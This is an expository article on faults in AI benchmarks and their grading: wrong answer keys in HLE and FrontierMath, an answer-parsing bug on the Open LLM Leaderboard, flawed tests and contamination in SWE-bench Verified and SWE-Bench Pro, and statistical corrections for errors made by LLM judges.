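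*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question, answer and worked solution, several models tried each question eight times, and a second group of experts made the decision. When a question seemed repairable, two teams independently proposed corrections, models generated further suggestions, and experts chose the final version. Zhai and colleagues left 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and could not settle the remaining 689.

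It would be wrong to conclude that 73% of the exam was broken. Many of the revisions changed only the worked solution, which has no effect on the marking. The scores allow a better estimate of the faults that matter:

| Model | Whole exam, original | Whole exam, revised | Edited questions, original | Edited questions, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
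| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

The "edited questions" are those in which Zhai and colleagues changed the question or the answer. Gemini gained 29.9 points on them, which raised its score on the whole exam by 7.8 points, so they must make up about 26% of the exam. Most of the other models' figures give the same share. Roughly a quarter of the text-only questions therefore had a fault that could affect a mark, and some of the 689 unsettled questions may have one too.

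The corrections changed the models' scores but not their ranking on the whole exam. The gap between Gemini and DeepSeek narrowed from 15.5 points to 11.8. If the faults had been spread evenly, correcting them would have widened the gaps instead.

The gap narrowed because the edited questions were easy for the weaker models. Going by its figures, Grok scored about 24% on the unedited questions and 43% on the edited ones. One likely reason is the difficulty filter, which may have let many of the edited questions into the exam because their keys were wrong rather than because they were hard. Any faulty questions among the unsettled ones would also lower the 24%. A less welcome possibility is that the new keys favour the answers models tend to give, because models helped with the repair. Most of the team works at Alibaba, which makes Qwen, but Qwen gained no more than the others.

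Some of the corrections are debatable. One question is about speculative decoding, a technique in which one model drafts text and another decides how much of it to accept. The task is to give the share accepted when the same model does both jobs. The original answer was slightly less than 1, because a graphics chip rounds numbers differently in the two steps. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, which is right in theory, but an engineer measuring a real system could defend the original answer.

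#### FrontierMath

Expert vetting didn't prevent similar errors in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI. In May 2026, a notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The total was higher after human review. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that, of 350 problems, 135 were corrected and 12 deleted in the June release, or 42% in all. Epoch does not say how many of these had a wrong answer and how many had an unclear question.

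The reported fault rates of 6.5% for MMLU, a quarter for HLE and 42% for FrontierMath use different definitions of a fault, so they don't form a precise trend. Still, harder benchmarks may be more prone to faults, because few people can solve a research-level problem and fewer will spend days checking someone else's solution.

### When the model corrects the experts

When a test is hard enough, a strong model's disagreement with the answer key becomes evidence that the key is wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from theoretical physicists. A typical calculation would take a world expert about a day or less. With web search and the ability to run code, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right. Claude Opus 5.5 got 46, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash got 27.

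Astra's score was lower at first because Chandra and colleagues had marked it wrong on several more problems. They then went back to the physicists who had supplied those problems. In each case the physicist's own solution contained a subtle error, and the corrected solution agreed with Astra's. Chandra and colleagues don't give the number of errors, but each one lowers the score on a 50-question test by two percentage points, so three would have given Astra 92% instead of 98%.

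A weaker model would have been much less useful for finding these errors. Suppose 6% of the physicists' answers were wrong and Astra was wrong 2% of the time, independently. When the two disagreed, the physicist would be wrong in about 76% of cases. With a model that is right only 54% of the time, as DeepSeek was, the physicist would be wrong in about 12% of disagreements, so most rechecks would find no error in the physicist's solution.

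Astra's one remaining failure was on a problem that no model solved. The problem gives a curve and asks for an equation that would produce it, and Chandra and colleagues concede that the intended solution plays on the terms of the question. After the final runs, they also found that two other questions did not specify a convention, so they accepted every convention the models had used.

The corrected key is probably reliable, because Astra and a physicist now agree on 49 answers that are very hard to guess. However, some of the physicists had used AI tools to work out their solutions, so a few answers in the key could be AI mistakes that Astra repeated.

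### Right answers in the wrong form

A correct key is not enough if the program that compares answers with it is faulty. Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of openly available models, included 1,324 hard problems from school and university mathematics. Models had to end with "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." A program found the answer in that sentence, converted it into a mathematical expression and compared it with the key. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) gives examples of failures at each step:

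| Step | What the model wrote | What the old program did |
|---|---|---|
| Find the answer | "So it's 1/9" | Found no answer |
| Find the answer | "Concluding he has 5 cars", with the 5 in a box | Found no answer |
| Convert it | An interval such as (−∞, −14) ∪ (−3, ∞) | Could not read it |
| Convert it | 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 | Read it as 0 |
| Compare it | 0.333333, where the key was 1/3 | Rejected it |
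| Compare it | k = 1, where the key was 1 | Rejected it |

In February 2025, Hugging Face replaced the program with a more flexible one, Math-Verify, and re-marked all 3,751 models ever submitted. On average, models were credited with 61 more correct answers, which raised their scores by 4.66 points. Algebra scores rose the most, by 8.27 points, probably because algebra answers are often sets or matrices. A few models gained nearly 90 points in a single subject.

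The old program marked some models down much more than others, which the average doesn't show. Scores for Alibaba's Qwen models more than doubled, and those for DeepSeek's models almost tripled, mainly because DeepSeek's models put their answers in a box, which the old program couldn't read. If the new marks are right, the old program had recognised fewer than half of Qwen's correct answers and not much more than a third of DeepSeek's. Because its sensitivity varied so much between models, the new marks changed their order. Nvidia's AceMath models took the top places in the mathematics ranking. On the overall leaderboard, which combined mathematics with other tasks, the first four places stayed the same, but many models lower down rose 200 places or more.

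The forum user SandInTheDunes had raised the problem much earlier, in a thread titled *Possibility that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct evaluation was not recorded correctly*. They pointed to a large gap between the mathematics scores of the base model and its chat-trained version, and quoted a complaint that correct answers were being counted as invalid. The leaderboard's staff replied that the chat-trained models didn't follow the format of the examples in the prompt.

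Both sides had a point. The leaderboard presented the result as a mathematics score, so a correct answer in a box should have counted. Rejecting answers in the wrong format makes sense when a program needs its input in a fixed format or when a test measures instruction-following.

A more flexible checker can make the opposite mistake and accept wrong answers. Accepting 0.333333 for 1/3 is sensible, but a similar allowance for rounding could pass an approximate answer to a question that requires an exact one. Hugging Face gives examples and score changes but no hand-marked sample, so its figures don't show how often Math-Verify accepts a wrong answer.

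Chandra and colleagues avoided most of the difficulty by asking for numbers instead of formulas. Physicists can write one formula in many equivalent ways and with different symbols, and using a judge to compare formulas would have added another source of error. So the questions give a value for every quantity, including some irrelevant ones. For instance, a question about how fast particles called axions turn into light gives a frequency, a refractive index and a speed, and the grader checks only the resulting rate. This works for calculations but not for proofs or explanations.

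### SWE-bench Verified and its tests

In 2023, researchers released SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. It checks a model's fixes with the tests that came with the original human fixes, and the model never sees those tests. OpenAI found that some of the tests rejected correct fixes and that some task descriptions were too vague. It had engineers review 1,699 tasks, with three engineers on each, and in August 2024 it published 500 that had passed as SWE-bench Verified.

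Developers routinely reported scores on the new set when they launched models. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, writes that the scores also appeared in sales decks, executive briefings and companies' plans for adopting AI. Progress then slowed, and the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. OpenAI wanted to know whether the slowdown was due to the models or the tasks.

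OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they raised. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138:

| Fault | Share of audited tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand a detail that the description doesn't mention | 35.5% | 49 |
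| Tests check for extra features that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |

One task is to change a tool that draws diagrams of Python code so that it takes account of type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds. The human fix happened to add a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests load a function of that name, so a fix that works but calls its function something else fails. In another task, the human fix dealt with three separate bugs and the tests cover all three, but the description mentions only one.

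OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 struggled with, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If no model could pass any of the 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the best result at the time. By comparison, the earlier estimate was that luck had inflated the benchmark's top score by 0.9 points.

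#### Contamination is a separate problem

OpenAI's second reason for retiring the benchmark was that the tasks and their solutions are public, so models may have seen them in training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task. Each model could reproduce the original fix, or details of the task's wording, for at least some tasks.

Faulty tests of the kind OpenAI found lower a score, but contamination raises it, partly by helping models pass those same tests. A test that requires the name `get_annotation` is nearly impossible to pass by skill alone but easy for a model that has memorized the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, which added 6.2 points to its score. The model's written reasoning for one of them referred to a later version of the software that had introduced a parameter the tests required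 but the task didn't explicitly mention. Better tests would stop rejecting correct fixes but would not remove the contamination.

On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI showed that the benchmark had faulty tasks and that contamination had occurred, but it didn't estimate how many points contamination had added to any model's score. Ganhotra objects that OpenAI published its conclusions but not its verdict on each task, so outsiders can't check the audit or recalculate old scores with the faulty tasks removed.

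#### The replacement had faults too

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automatic screen of the benchmark's 731 public tasks, which flagged 286 for closer inspection. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of the tasks broken, while human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

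A model can still pass a broken task. The best-scoring model had passed 587 of these tasks (80.3%). Even if it passed every sound task, it must also have passed between 56 and 105 of the broken ones. It may have guessed the hidden requirements or remembered them. Some of the tests were also so weak that an incomplete fix could pass.

#### Would a maintainer accept the code?

Maintainers, the people who look after a software project, decide whether to accept a proposed fix. The weak tests in SWE-Bench Pro show one way code can pass a benchmark and still fall short of what maintainers need. The engineers named weak tests as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, about 69 tasks, and the AI agents for 4.1%, about 30. On these tasks, a model can get full marks even if it leaves part of the requested feature unfinished. A maintainer who noticed would presumably send the work back.

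The true shortfall could be larger, because maintainers also care whether code is readable and fits the rest of the project, which tests of its output barely measure. According to OpenAI, developers wrote the original tests to check one particular change, often after long discussions with maintainers, and not to define every acceptable solution. Neither audit asked maintainers to review the fixes that passed, so neither measured the share they would accept. A pass rate of 80% therefore does not show that 80% of the fixes are ready to use.

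### What a second look can repair

A wrong answer key is the easiest fault to correct. Evaluators who kept the models' answers can re-mark them without rerunning any models, as Hugging Face did. They can do the same after fixing a test that requires an arbitrary function name. If a question is ambiguous, evaluators have to reword it and run every model on it again.

Some questions can't be corrected, and deleting them changes what the benchmark measures. Among the questions that failed the first check in the HLE audit, reviewers were unsure of the answers to roughly two thirds to three quarters of those in physics, engineering and the humanities, but they could usually decide in mathematics. Dropping the unsettled questions would therefore increase the exam's share of mathematics. Scores from before and after a repair are also not comparable, since the same models scored between 8 and 12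 points higher on the revised HLE.

Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to publish an audit trail with its scores. It would list what reviewers checked and removed, the hidden requirements in the tests, and the checks for leaked answers. It would also include a second score on any cleaner subset. Readers could then see how much of a model's lead depends on disputed tasks.

Rechecking only the items that a model failed can inflate its corrected score. Auditors often start with these items because that is where wrong keys and over-strict tests show up, but this misses wrong answers that the grader accepted. Suppose a model's true score on 1,000 questions is 80%, and the grader wrongly rejected 40 correct answers and wrongly accepted 40 wrong ones. The judged score is also 80%. An audit of the failures restores the 40 lost marks and leaves the 40 undeserved ones, so the "corrected" score is 84%.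 OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified looked only at tasks that o3 often failed, so it was well suited to explaining why scores had stalled but provided little evidence about undeserved passes.

Checking only one model's failures can also bias a comparison. For example, 30 questions might have wrong keys. On 20 of them, model A gives the correct answer and model B gives the key's wrong answer. On the other 10, the reverse is true.

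| Marks on the 30 questions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| With correct keys | 20 | 10 |
| With the original keys | 10 | 20 |
| After auditors recheck only A's failures | 30 | 0 |
| After auditors recheck only B's failures | 0 | 30 |

Rechecking only A's failures reveals the 20 wrong keys that lowered its mark. Correcting them moves 20 marks from B to A, but the 10 wrong keys that favour A remain. Each model's mark is still off by 10, as it was with the original key. Rechecking only B's failures instead would double that error to 20.

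This probably did little harm in *TheoPhysEval*, even though Chandra and colleagues describe rechecking only Astra's apparent errors. A model is very unlikely to match a physicist's wrong number by chance, so few wrong keys could have favoured any model. The risk is much greater on a multiple-choice test, where models often make the same mistakes as one another and may have memorised the key.

Auditors can avoid this bias by rechecking every question on which any of the models disagrees with the key, which in this example finds all 30 faults. This method still misses wrong answers in the key that every model also gives. To find those, auditors also need to check a random sample of the questions that all the models appear to get right.

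## Correcting scores for grader error, and the limits of correction

Auditing an answer key corrects individual marks, but rechecking ten thousand essays marked by a judge is impractical. An evaluator who knows how often the judge accepts wrong answers and rejects correct ones can estimate the true overall score without finding out which verdicts were mistaken.

### Working backwards from the judged score

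The error formula predicts the judged score from the true score and the judge's two error rates. Solving it for the true score gives

corrected score = (judged score + specificity − 1) / J

Statisticians call this the Rogan-Gladen correction, after Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, who published it in 1978. With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, a judged score of 60% becomes (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 = 50%. The calculation subtracts the 30 points this judge would give a model with no correct answers, then divides the remaining 30 by J, which is 0.6 here.

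To learn the error rates, the evaluator needs a calibration set, a sample of answers that both the judge and trusted humans have marked. Comparing the two sets of marks gives estimates of the judge's sensitivity and specificity. The corrected score is then uncertain for two reasons: the judge marked a limited number of answers, and the humans marked even fewer. Lee and colleagues combine the two in one formula:

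variance = [ s(1 − s)/n + (1 − θ)² × specificity(1 − specificity)/m₀ + θ² × sensitivity(1 − sensitivity)/m₁ ] / J²

Here s is the judged score, θ the corrected score, n the number of judged answers, and m₀ and m₁ the numbers of wrong and correct answers in the calibration set. Suppose the judge in the example marked 1,000 answers and humans labeled a calibration set of 100 correct and 100 wrong answers. The three terms are then 0.00024, 0.00053 and 0.00023. Dividing their sum by 0.36 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 5.2 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 40% to 60%. Three quarters of the variance comes from the calibration set, so even with an unlimited number of judged answers the interval would run from 41% to 59%.

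The variance grows as 1/J² because the correction divides by J, so it magnifies every error in the judged score and in the estimated error rates:

| Youden's J | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance multiplied by | 1.2 | 2.8 | 11 | 100 |
| Interval widened by | 1.1 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 10 |

Lee and colleagues say that about 200 human labels give an interval narrower than 10 points for this judge when the judged score is 30% and the number of judged answers is unlimited. This case is easy because a judged 30% corresponds to a true score of zero, and they cut off the part of the interval below zero. The figure of 200 also looks optimistic. With 100 labels of each kind, their interval formula gives a width of about 13 points, and getting below 10 takes about 180 of each. For a judged score of 60%, getting below 10 takes more than 600 labels in total.

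Splitting the labels unevenly can save some of this work. If nearly all the answers are correct, the judge's specificity hardly affects the result, so most of the labels should go to correct answers. Lee and colleagues choose the split using a pilot of about ten correct answers and ten wrong ones. But humans have to label an answer before anyone knows whether it is correct, so when wrong answers are rare, finding ten of them can take many more than ten labels.

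### When correction makes things worse

In simulations with 1,000 judged answers and 200 labels, the corrected interval contained the true score about 95% of the time, whatever the true score was. Lee and colleagues then tried the correction on Chatbot Arena votes for six early models, treating the human votes as the truth and using a tenth of them for calibration. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the correction brought the average error close to zero for every model, but the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide.

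Intervals that wide are a problem for rankings. This is how often the scores put all six models in the right order, over 100 random splits of the data:

| Judge | Share of votes used for calibration | Raw judged scores | Corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

GPT-4.1's raw scores were biased but usually in the right order. The correction removed the bias, but the small calibration set added enough noise to disrupt the order in half of the splits. With four times as much calibration data, the correction helped.

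An evaluator with 200 human labels could also ignore the judge and report the average human mark. If the true score is 50%, the interval is then about 14 points wide. The Rogan-Gladen correction, with the same 200 labels and unlimited verdicts from the example judge, gives an interval about 18 points wide, so using the judge here makes the estimate less precise. Lee and colleagues calculate that a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity can help only if both are above about 85%. At 90%, the corrected judge beats human marking alone only for true scores between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Arena votes was accurate enough to help, though Claude Opus 4.6 came fairly close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, where the judges agreed with people more often.

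### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan-Gladen correction uses human labels only to learn about the judge. If the labelled answers are a random sample of the model's own answers, the human marks are also direct evidence of its true score. Prediction-powered inference, a method from 2023, uses them that way:

estimate = average judge verdict on the large set + average of (human mark − judge mark) on the labelled set

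Suppose a judge accepts 60% of 10,000 answers, and both the judge and humans grade another 200 drawn at random from the same model's output. The humans reject 24 answers that the judge accepted and accept 8 that it rejected. The average difference between the human and judge scores is (8 − 24) / 200, or −8 points, so the corrected estimate is 60 − 8 = 52%, and the evaluator doesn't have to calculate the judge's sensitivity or specificity to get it.

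The estimate's variance is the variance of the judge's verdicts divided by 10,000, plus the variance of the differences between judge and human divided by 200. The differences vary less than the human marks because they are zero whenever judge and human agree. The 95% interval is therefore 52% ± 5.5 points, compared with ± 6.9 points for the 200 human marks alone.

With a bad judge, the differences between its verdicts and the human marks can vary more than the human marks themselves. A refinement called PPI++ therefore weights the judge's verdicts to minimise the variance of the estimate. As the judge gets worse, the weight approaches zero and the estimate approaches the human average. The Rogan-Gladen correction has no such fallback, and it magnifies the noise when J is small.

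#### What each method assumes

The two methods behave differently when the calibration answers are easier or harder than the answers being scored. Prediction-powered inference assumes that the average difference between human and judge is the same in both sets. The Rogan-Gladen correction assumes that the sensitivity and specificity are the same. If the example judge gives 60% to a model with a true score of 50%, the results depend on the calibration answers like this:

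| True score of the calibration answers | Human minus judge | Prediction-powered estimate | Rogan-Gladen estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | −20 points | 40% | 50% |
| 50% | −10 points | 50% | 50% |
| 75% | 0 | 60% | 50% |

Lee and colleagues simulated this range and found the same pattern, which is their main reason for preferring Rogan-Gladen. It's a good reason if the labels come from an old dataset. But if the evaluator labels a random sample of the answers being scored, the sample matches the full set on average, so there is no need to assume a match. The advantage of Rogan-Gladen also disappears if the judge's error rates depend on something besides correctness, such as length or topic. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest measuring the rates separately for, say, short and long answers.

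### Why a judge rarely replaces most of the human labels

Dorner and colleagues asked how much human marking a judge can save at best. They express it as a multiplier. If 100 human labels plus a judge give an estimate as precise as 150 human labels alone, the multiplier is 1.5. For right-or-wrong marks, they prove that no unbiased method can have a multiplier above

1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's marks and the human ones. Prediction-powered inference with the best weight reaches this limit when the supply of judge verdicts is unlimited. In the example above, ρ is 0.69, so the 200 labels could be worth at most about 380.

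They then prove that ρ² is at most one half whenever the judge's agreement rate is at least 50% but no higher than the model's true score. The multiplier is then at most 2, however many answers the judge marks. For example, if a model has a true score of 90% and a judge agrees with humans 90% of the time, the model gets a tenth of the questions wrong and the judge misgrades a tenth of the answers. If half of those grading mistakes are wrongful rejections, then half of all the judge's rejections are wrong, and human labels are needed to identify which ones.

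| Situation | True score | Agreement rate | 100 human labels are worth at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's errors split evenly | 90% | 90% | 125 |
| All its errors are wrongful rejections | 90% | 90% | 180 |
| Judge accepts 95% of answers at random | 95% | 90.5% | 100 |
| Marking is much easier than answering, errors split evenly | 60% | 98% | about 1,200 |

The third judge is unbiased and has a respectable agreement rate, but its verdicts are worthless because they are unrelated to correctness. Evaluators need human labels even for an unbiased judge, because they can't show that it is unbiased without them.

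The limit of 2 applies where judging an answer is about as hard as producing it. The last row shows the main exception, where the judge has the correct answer or the task's solutions are easy to verify. The agreement rate can then be far above the model's score. If the judge makes only half as many mistakes as the model, the limit for prediction-powered inference rises from 2 to 4. The proof also assumes that the evaluator picks answers for human marking uniformly at random and ignores what the questions are about. Grouping questions by type and sampling within each group can do slightly better, but in tests by Dorner and colleagues it rarely saved more than half of the labels for the best models.

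Actual savings were usually smaller than the limit. On MMLU and MT-Bench, the multiplier stayed below 2 except when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a yes or no helped somewhat. With Llama-3.1-405B as the judge, the multiplier rose slightly above 2 for Llama-3-70B, which was five points less accurate than the judge, but not for the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The theorem depends only on how the judge compares with the model it marks, so it still applies even though these models are old.

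### Reusing one model's error rates for another

This limit concerns the labels for one model. To rank twenty models, an evaluator would have to pay for twenty sets of labels. The evaluator could instead measure the judge's error rates once and reuse them, which is valid if the rates are the same for every model. Fiedler tested what happens when the rates differ between models.

The test compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on the 717 biology questions of MMLU-Pro. A third of the questions served for calibration and the rest for scoring. Fiedler treated Qwen as an established model whose answers humans had already marked, and Gemma as a challenger with no labels of its own. On the scored questions, Gemma was truly 4.8 points better, with 76.6% against 71.8%. Both judges were much worse at marking Gemma's answers (95% intervals in brackets):

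| Judge | J on Gemma 3 12B | J on Qwen 2.5 7B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 0.09 (−0.06 to 0.25) | 0.38 (0.28 to 0.49) | −0.29 (−0.46 to −0.13) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 (0.03 to 0.34) | 0.53 (0.42 to 0.64) | −0.35 (−0.51 to −0.19) |

These are the resulting estimates of Gemma's lead, in points:

| Method | Labels used | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
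| Raw judged scores | None | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan-Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | Qwen only | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | Both, twice the cost | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++ | Both, same total cost | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |
| PPI++ | Both, twice the cost | +14.2 (+9.0 to +19.5) | +13.3 (+8.2 to +18.5) |

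The raw scores already had the wrong model ahead. Correcting them with Qwen's error rates made the mistake much larger, and the whole interval still lay on the wrong side of zero. Anyone reading only that result would conclude that Qwen was clearly better.

Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's, so Qwen's error rates were the wrong ones for correcting Gemma's score. Gemma's judged score was 69.9%. At Qwen's error rates, a model that got everything wrong would still score 60.5%, only 9.4 points lower. Dividing that difference by Qwen's J of 0.38 gave Gemma a corrected score of about 24%, when its true score was 76.6%.

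In general, when an evaluator borrows error rates from an old model to correct a new one, the corrected score is wrong by

[ θ × (new sensitivity − old sensitivity) − (1 − θ) × (new specificity − old specificity) ] / old J

where θ is the new model's true score. For Gemma in biology, this predicts an error of about −46 points, which accounts for most of the actual −52.

With the same amount of labelling, prediction-powered inference correctly put Gemma ahead, but it overstated the lead roughly threefold, and three of its four intervals exclude the true value. With a judge this poor, the method relies mostly on the labelled questions, and Gemma probably did unusually well on those by chance. Borrowing labels doesn't avoid the problem either. Fiedler proves that prediction-powered inference with shared labels is unbiased only with a weight of 1/J, which makes it the Rogan-Gladen correction.

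Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them. In biology, both would have been clear warnings. These measures are less reliable when the two error rates differ between models in opposite directions. On engineering questions, Mistral Large rejected 64% of Gemma's wrong answers and 80% of Qwen's, and accepted 71% of Gemma's correct answers and 65% of Qwen's. These differences partly cancel in J, and the interval for the difference in J includes zero. But both raise Gemma's judged score relative to Qwen's, so they add up in the bias. The shared correction gave Gemma a lead of 20.8 points (interval 12.2 to 31.9), when the true lead was 1.2. Comparing sensitivity and specificity separately would have revealed the grader's lower specificity on Gemma's answers, because the interval for that difference excludes zero.

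#### Agents and random audits

The problem may be worse for agents, because a judge has to read a long record of actions and the records differ greatly between agents. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis in which three judges of web agents recognised 84% to 88% of successes in the shortest third of the records but only 18% to 48% in the longest third. A judge like that would penalise an agent that succeeds by taking many steps, even if the agent's identity were hidden.

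Ameur and colleagues applied the Rogan-Gladen correction, using accurate average error rates, to a partly simulated benchmark with four agents. In 250 attempts, the corrected scores never put the agents in the right order, and the bias for one agent was 24.5 points. In a second simulation, measuring error rates separately for 48 types of record required a great deal of data, and even with 4,800 labels the average error was 7.7 points.

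They recommend a random audit instead. Each answer has a known chance of going to a human, and the evaluator adds the human-minus-judge differences to the judge's scores, giving more weight to answers that were less likely to be audited. This is prediction-powered inference with unequal sampling, so the auditor can check a larger share of the kinds of answer where the judge is least certain. With 12% of the records audited, the average error was about 2 points. They don't report the number of records, so we can't tell from the comparison how many labels this saves. The results also come from simulations, and the method has yet to be tried on live agents and judges.

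An auditor who checks the interval after each new label and stops when it looks decisive will be wrong too often. In simulations, Ameur and colleagues recalculated an ordinary 95% interval after each of 3,000 records. Every interval contained the true score in only 53.5% of runs, compared with 99.5% for wider intervals designed for repeated checking.

### Panels of judges

If one judge is unreliable, taking the majority verdict of several works well as long as their mistakes are independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far from independent these mistakes are, using nine models from seven companies as judges. Most of the tasks asked the judges to classify how two sentences are related, for instance whether one follows from the other, and 100 people had labelled each item.

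The mistakes of two judges had an average correlation of 0.39. A standard formula from survey sampling converts this into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

For nine judges, this is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise it above 2.6.

| Task | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Prediction for independent judges |
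|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI (choosing the likelier explanation) | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench (choosing the better answer) | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Even when the judges agreed unanimously on MNLI, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors were independent. Choosing one judge per company did not help, and each of the three most similar pairs consisted of judges from different companies. Asking the judges to reason first made their mistakes slightly more alike. Weighting the judges by accuracy, or by error rates inferred from their disagreements, closed at most 11% of the gap between their actual performance and that of independent voters.

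When an evaluator has no trusted labels to show which judge is best, a panel is safer than a judge picked at random. On MNLI, the majority vote of nine judges was 4.5 points more accurate than the average individual judge, who scored 67.5%. Some of the judges' shared mistakes may also be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. Ambiguity doesn't explain all of them, though, because the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 independent votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed.

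In theory, a panel can remove the need for human labels. Ameur and colleagues restate a classical result that the pattern of agreement among three judges determines the true score and all their error rates, provided each judge is better than chance and their errors are independent. When they made the judges' errors increasingly dependent in a simulation, the method's average error rose from under 1 point to 3.4. A 10% human audit kept it at 1 point or less. Evaluators can't tell from the three judges' verdicts how dependent the errors are, so they need outside evidence, such as human labels, to know how far to trust the result.

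#### Weighting the judges

Some panels give more weight to judges whose votes respond strongly to differences in quality. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that a preference for the first or second answer can make a judge look unresponsive when it isn't. Its model extends Bradley-Terry with a slope for each judge, which measures how strongly the judge's votes respond to quality, and with terms for answer order, length and shared model family.

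Leaving out answer order shrinks the estimated slope by a factor of about 1 − D² when the answers are close in quality, where D is how much more often the judge picks the first of two equally good answers than the second. A judge that picks the first 90% of the time has a D of 0.8, so its estimated slope is about 36% of the real value. Showing every pair in both orders and averaging doesn't fix this, because the judge's votes still respond less to quality than they would without the order preference.

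On MT-Bench, the correction model ranked Claude v1 first when it left out answer order. Adding answer order put GPT-4 first, in line with the human votes. On three of four datasets, it also changed which three judges looked worst and might have been dropped. This is an improvement, but the model can only correct for preferences that someone has thought to include.

### Putting bounds on the error

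With few human labels, the estimated error rates can be far off by chance. To limit this, Shen and colleagues use the human labels to calculate a 75% interval for each error rate. They then find the failure rate, and the error rates within those intervals, that together make all the human and automatic marks most probable. On toxic comments and unsafe chatbot replies, this lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods such as PPI++. Estimating separately for answers on which the judge was more or less confident lowered it by up to about 30%.

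These gains are equivalent to roughly 10% and 40% more human labels. The method achieves them by introducing some bias, which is why the limit Dorner and colleagues proved doesn't apply. If the range is wrong, the bias remains however much data the evaluator collects, so the method is most useful when labels are scarce.

Where nobody has calibrated the judge on some kinds of task, an evaluator can report a range of possible scores. One agent then ranks above another only if its whole range is higher. In an example from Ameur and colleagues, the calibrated tasks contribute 44.5 points to an agent's score, and the uncalibrated tasks make up 20% of the total. The score must therefore lie between 44.5%, if the agent failed every uncalibrated task, and 64.5%, if it succeeded at them all. The true score was 52.5%. Assuming that the judge's error rates on short records applied everywhere gave an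 estimate of 43.1%, which is outside the possible range.

Another approach is to leave the scores uncorrected and test whether plausible grading errors could change the conclusions. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), which compares how safely models behave across countries, randomly flipped its judge's labels at the observed disagreement rates 1,000 times. The average rank correlation with the original ranking stayed between 0.93 and 0.98. As *XL-SafetyBench* acknowledges, this test covers random errors and not systematic bias. Flipping every model's labels at the same rates rarely changes the models' order. Rerunning the judge has the same weakness. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, the top model was the same in every rerun of every judge, but this is weak evidence that the model deserved first place.

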